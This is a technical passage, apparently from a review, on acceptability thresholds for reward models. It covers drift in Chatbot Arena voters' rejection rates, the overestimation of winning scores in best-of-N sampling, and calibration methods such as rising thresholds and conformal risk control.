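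Chen and colleagues tested the website's effect on rejections using the public history of its code. Developers changed the voting page 56 times during the period, including eleven major changes. Rejections rose between changes, while the page stayed the same. At the major changes, the rejection rate moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points, the same as at 36 dates with no major change nearby.

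One sudden jump remains on 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, when daily traffic rose by about 30% and rejections rose by 8.7 points. Standards are unlikely to rise that much overnight, so an influx of different voters seems a more likely cause. Without that week, the trend is 1.56 points a month.

### New voters and returning voters

Chen and colleagues tested whether rejections rose because individual voters changed their standards or because later users were more sceptical than early ones. They followed 24,508 voters who used the site over at least a month. After adjusting for which models each voter saw, a voter's rejection rate rose by an average of 1.90 points a month. Rejections also rose when voters judged the same pair of models again more than a month later, although this comparison uses only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

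Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. In August 2024, a person's first recorded vote on a given pair was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote in May 2023. A change in who was voting may also have contributed to the rise, since later newcomers may be different kinds of people as well as having seen better chatbots.

The log identifies voters by network address, so one person may appear as several voters. Everyone in an office can also share an address, so some of the change within a "voter" could come from new people at the same address. Returning voters are also a self-selected group. They make up 6% of the identifiers but cast 29% of the votes on unchanged pairs.

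Chen and colleagues explain the rise with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. In this theory, people judge things against a reference level set by all their past experience of similar things, so an unchanged chatbot seems worse as chatbots in general improve. A single encounter should therefore matter little. Consistent with this, voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on the next pair, and in one version of the analysis they were slightly milder.

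The data do not show that better models caused the higher standards. The average rating of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line over time (its correlation with the date was 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the votes equally well. The log also does not record which other chatbots people had used.

### Correcting the drift with unchanged models

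A team that needs a constant standard can measure the drift on models that stay the same and subtract it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how the rejection rate changed from month to month on pairs that did not include it. They then subtracted these month effects from the votes on the model's own pairs.

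Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month, and rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one. So the drift on other models' pairs mostly predicts the drift on a given model's pairs, which would not be the case if each model had deteriorated separately.

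The correction removes any change that affects all models alike, whatever its cause. If people started asking harder questions, the month effects would include that too. The correction's success therefore helps make figures comparable, but it is not further evidence that voters became pickier. Chen and colleagues note that saved answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference, because they would also hold the task constant.

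For a reward model, subtracting the drift from $R$ makes more sense than subtracting it from the rejection rate. A fall of 0.50 in the rewards raises a rejection rate of 3% to about 5%, and a rate of 50% to 62%, so a fixed correction in percentage points would be too large for good responses and too small for poor ones. Suppose a set of saved responses scores 1.00 on average in January and 0.50 in June. A new response that scores 0.20 in June would have scored about 0.70 by January's standard.

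Which score to use depends on the decision. A developer checking whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one needs the corrected score of 0.70, while a service that wants to satisfy its users in June needs 0.20, because those users now expect more. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of score. They also warn against pooling acceptability labels from different years, which reflect different standards.

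Fixing one model's score on a pairwise leaderboard does not correct for this drift. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes how the site sets the score of one unchanged model, Mixtral 8x7B, to 1,114 whenever it calculates ratings for its charts of scores over time. This makes the other models' scores comparable across dates. But Mixtral would still score 1,114 if voters found its answers unacceptable twice as often as before.

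### Later Arena data

The log that Chen and colleagues used ends in August 2024, so it cannot show whether standards kept rising after that. LMArena has since released the full text of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, including "both are bad" votes. Researchers could use these to check whether voters judged answers to the same or similar prompts more harshly over time. LMArena's analysis does not report a trend in rejections. Bakshi and colleagues use the "both are bad" votes to study related models and do not test for drift.

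The 2025 rejection rate is difficult to compare directly with the earlier one. In May 2025, the site introduced an interface that lets people vote several times in one conversation, and about 30% of votes in the new data are follow-ups. After a "both are bad" vote, the next two models continue from the rejected answers, which may make another rejection more likely. The shares of hard and coding prompts also rose, although LMArena had meanwhile changed the language model that labels them.

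*RSI Arena* (2026) describes a much smaller site that offered the same four voting options as Chatbot Arena and ran for four days in 2026, partly at a research conference. Its users called both answers bad in 129 of 1,291 valid votes (10%). Because the site's models and voters differed from Chatbot Arena's, this figure does not show whether people's standards rose or fell after 2024.

No published response from other researchers has turned up so far. At least one press report misread the research. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, says the researchers believe that users stopped telling better answers from worse ones. The flat trend in the stronger model's share of picks suggests that users did not stop.

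Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether using better chatbots raises people's standards. Some participants would use a stronger chatbot and others a weaker one on matched tasks, and everyone would then judge the same saved pairs of answers. Each person would say which answer is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable. Repeating the judgements later would show how long any effect lasts. Researchers could also include answers with known flaws and check whether people notice them more often, to distinguish a higher threshold from closer reading.

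## Using a threshold to choose among many responses

A service that samples several responses to each prompt can use the zero threshold to decide when to stop sampling and whether to answer. Both decisions depend on the highest score in a group, which tends to overestimate that response's true reward. We therefore need to distinguish the true normalized reward, $R$, from the reward model's estimate, $\hat R$.

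### Why the winner's score is an overestimate

In best-of-N sampling, a response can get the highest $\hat R$ by being good or by being overrated. On a hard prompt, where nearly every response is bad, most high scores come from overrating.

Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses to one prompt are normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and a response is acceptable if its true reward is above zero. Then 2.3% of responses are acceptable. The reward model adds an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. The highest of 16 scores averages 0.50, which is 2.50 above the average response. Because true reward and error vary equally, half of that lead is error on average, so the top-scoring response has an average true reward of −0.75. A false acceptance occurs when that response scores above zero but its true reward is below zero.

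| N | Winner's average score | Winner's average true reward | Chance of a false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 6% |
| 4 | −0.54 | −1.27 | 23% |
| 16 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 57% |
| 64 | 1.31 | −0.34 | 67% |
| 256 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 2.59 | 0.30 | 35% |

Drawing more responses always improves the winner on average, but up to about 40 responses, it also makes a false acceptance more likely. Although a bad response usually scores below zero, a group of many bad responses usually includes at least one that scores zero or higher.

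The overestimate would disappear if the reward model accounted for the prompt's difficulty. It would then lower a raw score of 0.50 to −0.75, its best estimate of the true reward, and the winning response's score would be correct on average. A reward model that is accurate only on average over all prompts lowers scores too little on hard prompts and too much on easy ones. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies when a language model should abandon a line of reasoning, warns more generally that a threshold on an estimated value matches a threshold on the true value only if the estimate is calibrated.

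### Rho and Lee's argument and its conditions

Rho and Lee argue that false acceptances rise with N on any hard prompt. Let $p_g$ be the chance that a single response is acceptable, and $P_{FA}(N)$ the chance of a false acceptance with N responses. Now add one more. If the new response is bad, it can replace the winner with a bad response that scores even higher, but it can't turn a false acceptance into a correct decision. If it is good, it can displace a bad winner but can't create a false acceptance. So

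$$P_{FA}(N+1) - P_{FA}(N) = (1-p_g)\,A_N - p_g\,B_N,$$

where $A_N$ is the average increase caused by a bad newcomer and $B_N$ the average decrease caused by a good one. Neither is ever negative.

Rho and Lee arrange the terms differently and mistakenly say that the last one is mostly positive when $p_g$ is small. That term measures the effect of replacing a bad response with a good one, which can only reduce false acceptances. Their conclusion still holds, but only when $(1-p_g)A_N$ is larger than $p_g B_N$. A small $p_g$ makes this likely when N is small. But $A_N$ shrinks as N grows, because the pool already contains a bad response with a high score, and $p_g B_N$ eventually becomes the larger term. In the example above, false acceptances start to fall at about 40 responses. If the policy never produces an acceptable response, the chance of a false acceptance can only rise as N grows.

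Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that as N grows, the chance that the highest-scoring of N responses is correct approaches the share of correct responses among those with the highest possible scores. If the scoring errors are normally distributed, that share approaches 100%. If the policy can produce bad responses that get the highest scores by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, the share may be close to zero.

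How well a score picks the best of many responses can vary greatly between tasks. Iyengar used a combined score from many weak verifiers to pick the best of 4 to 64 answers to each question. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the picked answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language model judges accepted or rejected the answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the picked answer was right only about 43% of the time, less often than when a single judge's verdict was used.

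### Returning the first response that passes

A system that stops at the first response above the threshold behaves differently. Let $a$ be the chance that a response is acceptable and passes, and $b$ the chance that it is unacceptable and passes. Iyengar's formula for accept-or-reject verifiers implies that the chance of returning a bad response within N attempts is

$$\frac{b}{a+b}\Big(1-(1-a-b)^N\Big).$$

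Suppose 5% of the responses to a prompt are acceptable, and the reward model passes 90% of the acceptable ones and 10% of the others. Then $a = 0.045$ and $b = 0.095$. The chance of a false acceptance is 9.5% with one attempt and 62% with sixteen, and it approaches 68% as the number of attempts grows. More attempts make the system answer more often, but 68% of the responses it returns are bad regardless of the number of attempts. On an easier prompt, where half of the responses are acceptable, only 10% of the responses that the same reward model passes are bad.

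*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes from a similar calculation that false positives impose a permanent ceiling, and that more sampling fully makes up for false negatives, which only slow the search. The claim about false negatives holds only if the reward model has no false positives. If the model in the example passed 45% of acceptable responses instead of 90%, the share of good responses among those returned would fall from 32% to 19%, and more attempts would not restore it.

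Resampling also shifts the returned answers toward harder tasks, since easy ones end early. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They generated 200 solutions to each task, used the benchmark's own tests to accept or reject them, and counted a solution as correct only if it also passed a much larger set of tests. A correct solution earned 1 point, a false acceptance lost between 0 and 8, and returning nothing earned 0. With a realistic penalty for false acceptances, the best limit on attempts was often five or fewer, even with free computing. For weak models and high penalties, it was sometimes zero.

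Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked this pattern in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before its answers included both a pass and a failure, then asked human experts to re-examine answers that an automatic verifier had passed. The experts judged 28% of these answers to be false positives on problems needing two attempts, 35% on those needing three or four, and 49% on those needing five to eight. Two language models put the false positive rate for the hardest group much lower, at 24% and 13%, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated it. The experts judged whether the mathematics was right, a stricter and more objective question than whether a user would accept the answer.

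### Batches and a rising threshold

Rho and Lee's remedy, which they call best of mini-N in-loop, splits the N responses into equal batches. The system generates a batch, finds the highest-scoring response so far and compares its score with a threshold. If the score clears the threshold, the system returns that response and stops. Otherwise it generates the next batch. If no response has cleared the threshold after the last batch, the system either returns the best one or declines to answer.

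For speed, the threshold stays at zero. For reliability, it rises with the number of responses generated so far, so that drawing more responses does not make acceptance easier. To set it, the developer collects scores on hard prompts. Let $F(t)$ be the share of these scores at or below $t$. A single response fails to clear zero with probability $F(0)$, and the best of N fails to clear $t$ with probability $F(t)^N$. The threshold $t_N$ makes the two equal:

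$$F(t_N)^N = F(0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(t_N) = F(0)^{1/N}.$$

If 90% of the hard-prompt scores are below zero and N is 16, then $F(t_N) = 0.9^{1/16} = 0.993$, so the threshold is the 99.3rd percentile of those scores. The best of 16 responses then has a 10% chance of passing, the same as a single response at a threshold of zero. If the threshold stayed at zero, the best of 16 would have an 81% chance. Rho and Lee also rule out thresholds below zero.

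To find hard prompts, they generate 150 responses to each candidate prompt and count how many the reward model scores above zero. They call a prompt hard if the count is low enough to reject a 5% success rate at the 1% significance level. Under the binomial distribution, this means at most one of the 150 responses scores above zero.

### What the calibration leaves out

The calibration uses no annotator labels. $F(0)$ is the share of responses that the reward model scores as unacceptable, and the same model's scores also determine which prompts count as hard. Suppose all 150 responses to a prompt are bad, but the model wrongly scores 15 of them above zero. This prompt can produce false acceptances, yet it fails the test for hardness and is left out of the calibration. The thresholds therefore come from prompts on which the model already rejects almost everything. They keep the acceptance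 rate steady on those prompts, which does not guarantee control of the false acceptance rate.

The strict test also makes the thresholds hard to estimate. On each hard prompt, at most one of the 150 scores is above zero, so $F(0)$ is at least 99.3%, and the threshold for 16 responses is at or beyond the 99.96th percentile. If 100 prompts qualify, there are 15,000 scores, but the estimate of the threshold depends on only the top six or so.

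Checking after every batch causes a separate error. The formula for $t_N$ assumes a single check at the end, but each earlier check is another chance to exit. Take two equal batches. The system continues past the first check with probability $F(0)$. It then fails to exit at the second only if all N/2 new responses are at or below $t_N$, which has probability $F(t_N)^{N/2} = F(0)^{1/2}$. The chance of never exiting is therefore

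$$F(0)\times F(0)^{1/2} = F(0)^{1.5}.$$

With $F(0) = 0.9$ this is 85.4%, so the system accepts something 14.6% of the time instead of the intended 10%. With eight equal batches the exponent is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac18 = 2.72$, and the acceptance rate reaches 25%. A developer can remove the error by using the final threshold, $t_N$, at every check, though the system will then exit early less often. It accepts a response only if at least one of the N responses exceeds $t_N$, which has probability $1 - F(0)$ however many checks there are.

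### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested the procedure on the film reviews described earlier, with simulated annotators and a sentiment classifier as the ground truth. For the policy, they trained a very small language model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, on positive reviews to continue a review from its first few words. They trained the reward model on 10,000 simulated choices, in each of which the annotator picked one of two continuations or rejected both, and used 500 other prompts to set the thresholds. The thresholds were 0.26 for 4 responses, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

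With ordinary best-of-N sampling and a cut-off of zero, false acceptances across all test prompts rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, even though the average true reward also rose. The count probably rose partly because the system accepted more responses of every kind, so the increase alone does not show that an accepted response became less trustworthy.

The next table compares three methods with a budget of 32 responses. The two batch methods use two batches of 16.

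| | Best of 32, threshold of zero | Two batches, rising threshold | Two batches, threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| False acceptances | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Accepted responses that are truly acceptable | 88.0% | 94.3% | 87.0% |
| Truly acceptable winners that pass (recall) | 95.4% | 65.7% | 95.4% |
| Truly unacceptable winners that pass | 54.1% | 15.8% | 54.0% |

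Rho and Lee say they used 1,000 test prompts, but the counts for each batch method add up to 2,000, and they don't explain the difference. The percentages agree with the counts, so the comparison between methods may well be sound, but the counts are not per thousand prompts.

Rho and Lee emphasise the 70% fall in false acceptances. The rising threshold avoided 147 false acceptances but also lost 486 correct ones, or 3.3 for each false one avoided. If the system declines whenever nothing passes, the rising threshold is worthwhile only where returning a bad answer is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as withholding a good one. The average true reward fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466, but that average is for the best response found, whether or not the system would return it.

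The experiment also compares a threshold of zero with much higher ones, so it doesn't show that a threshold has to rise. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would probably have removed many of the same errors. Even a threshold of 0.75 is not demanding, since it corresponds to a 68% chance that an annotator would accept the response.

The threshold of zero cut the average time by about 22% and gave 225 false acceptances, compared with 210. Generation must have stopped after the first batch for most prompts, which halves the number of responses. The time fell by less than half, probably because a graphics processor generates the responses in a batch in parallel.

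The experiment shows that a network can recover a zero built into the simulation well enough to be useful. Because the zero was built in, the experiment cannot establish whether human annotators share one or whether it stays constant. Evidence from Chatbot Arena suggests that it changes. I have found no published test of the procedure with human rejections.

### Thresholds for software agents

Iyengar's experiments support raising the threshold with N in a more realistic setting. They use software agents' attempts to fix 492 real programming issues. A language model estimates the probability that each fix works, and the project's own tests determine whether it does. Declining to submit a fix counts as a failure. With a single attempt, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and left nothing to submit. A planning method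 that chose the threshold from labelled examples used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

The reason differs from Rho and Lee's. With many attempts, rejecting a good fix does little harm because another is likely to follow, so the system can be strict. On a hard prompt, there may be no other good response, and being strict then leads to a refusal. On new issues, Iyengar's method fell 0.33 percentage points short of the best possible choice of thresholds, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.62 points short.

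Asking several judges reduces false acceptances only if the judges make different mistakes. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict changed the final success rate by less than half a point, though on GPQA it raised it by up to 4.8 points.

### Stopping when another response is not worth its cost

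Another line of work also stops early but asks whether a further response would pay for itself. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each response as a box in Pandora's Box, a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Opening a box costs $c$ and reveals a reward, and the player keeps the best reward found. When all boxes are alike, the best rule is to stop once the best reward exceeds a threshold $t$ that satisfies

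$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat R - t,\, 0)\big] = c.$$

At the threshold $t$, the expected gain from one more response equals its cost. The method estimates $t$ as the scores come in, since their distribution isn't known in advance. The loss from not knowing the distribution provably becomes negligible. On two standard datasets, the method matched the average reward of best-of-N sampling with 15% to 35% fewer responses.

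*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) calculates the most that such rules could save, measuring each response by its percentile among the policy's responses to the same prompt. The best of N responses has an average percentile of $N/(N+1)$. A rule that checks responses one at a time and stops at the first one above a fixed percentile can match that average percentile with an average of $(N+1)/2$ responses. For N = 16, that is 8.5 responses, or 47% fewer.

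These rules don't determine whether a response is acceptable. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt raises $t$ by the same constant, so the rules stop at the same point whatever $C(x)$ is and work equally well with ordinary Bradley-Terry scores.

### Guarantees from labelled answers

To limit false acceptances, a developer needs labels from people. Conformal methods use a set of labelled prompts to choose a threshold with a stated error rate on new prompts. This guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, and whatever their distribution.

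*Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses one such method, conformal risk control, to decide when a language model should abstain. Applied to best-of-N sampling, it would work as follows. People judge the winning response on each of $n$ prompts. For a threshold $t$, let $k(t)$ be the number of prompts on which the winner scores above $t$ but people reject it. The developer then takes the lowest $t$ for which

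$$\frac{k(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 allows for the next prompt producing an error. With 499 labelled prompts and a limit $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold may accept at most 24 bad winners. The chance of a false acceptance on a new prompt is then at most 5%, provided that the prompt comes from the same mixture as the labelled ones.

People judge the winners themselves, so the labels already account for the overestimate that comes from picking the highest score, but the developer must use the same N in calibration and in service. The method also requires that $k(t)$ never rise as $t$ rises. This holds if the system always generates N responses. If the system exits early, $k(t)$ can rise, because a higher threshold could skip a good response in the first batch and return a bad one from the second.

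The 5% is a share of all prompts, including those the system declines to answer. *Pause and Reflect* points out that a system that never answers meets any limit. A system that answers 10% of prompts could be wrong in half of its answers and still meet a limit of 5%. In Rho and Lee's results, the 63 false acceptances are 3.2% of all cases, 15.8% of the truly unacceptable winners and 5.6% of the accepted responses, which is the rate that matters to a user who receives an answer.

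Other methods control the error rate among accepted answers. According to the overview in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), COIN limits this rate with high probability by using an upper confidence bound, and the more recent LEC uses a less cautious calculation that accepts more answers. For example, if people reject 6 of 300 answers that passed a threshold fixed in advance, the observed error rate is 2%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 4%.

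| Rule | What sets the threshold | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Zero threshold | Rejections in the training data | Nothing beyond the accuracy of the reward model |
| Rho and Lee's rising threshold | Reward-model scores on hard prompts | The acceptance rate on those prompts, with a single check |
| Pandora's Box | Scores and the cost of a response | The balance between score and cost |
| Conformal risk control | People's verdicts on winners | False acceptances as a share of all prompts |
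| COIN | People's verdicts on accepted answers | False acceptances as a share of accepted answers |

Since these guarantees hold for any score, a developer could apply them to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model without collecting rejections for training. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), which filters out text with poorly supported claims, makes the same point about its own scores. But the level of a Bradley-Terry model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt, and one threshold would have to serve all prompts. The system might have to withhold every good summary that scores 2 to keep out a bad proof that scores 3. A normalized reward puts the prompts on a common scale, so the system can meet the same limit on errors while withholding fewer good answers.

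The guarantees hold on average over prompts, so a system could be wrong on every question about medicines and still stay within its error limit if such questions are rare. They also no longer hold when conditions change. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data and for this reason claims no formal guarantee. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) likewise distinguishes a threshold tuned to reach 95% accuracy on past data from one with a guarantee.

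A new policy is one such change. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of two Llama models under 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9, about what chance would produce. A team that upgrades its policy and keeps its old threshold should therefore expect a larger share of wrong answers to pass, even though there will be fewer wrong answers overall.

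### Putting a refusal among the candidates

A system can also decline to answer without a numerical threshold if one of the candidates is a refusal. Best-of-N sampling then returns the refusal whenever it scores higher than every attempted answer. The refusal serves as a reference response, and its score is the zero point for judging the others.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built training data that suit this design. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and gave four language models ten passages with each question. In half of the cases they removed the passage that contained the answer, and a response that said the evidence was insufficient was then preferred to any attempt to answer. The data contain 1,220 preference pairs, labelled by a language model instead of lawyers. Training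 reward models on such pairs, together with general ones, raised their accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points. Length was a complication because refusals are short and some scoring methods favour short responses whatever they contain.

A higher score for the refusal means only that declining is better than the answer it is compared with. The selection effect also remains, because the refusal is one fixed text compared with the most overrated of N answers.

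Developers can instead train the policy to decline by itself. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the policy is right with probability $p$, answering earns $2p - 1$ on average, so it should abstain when $p$ is below 50%, just as with the zero threshold.
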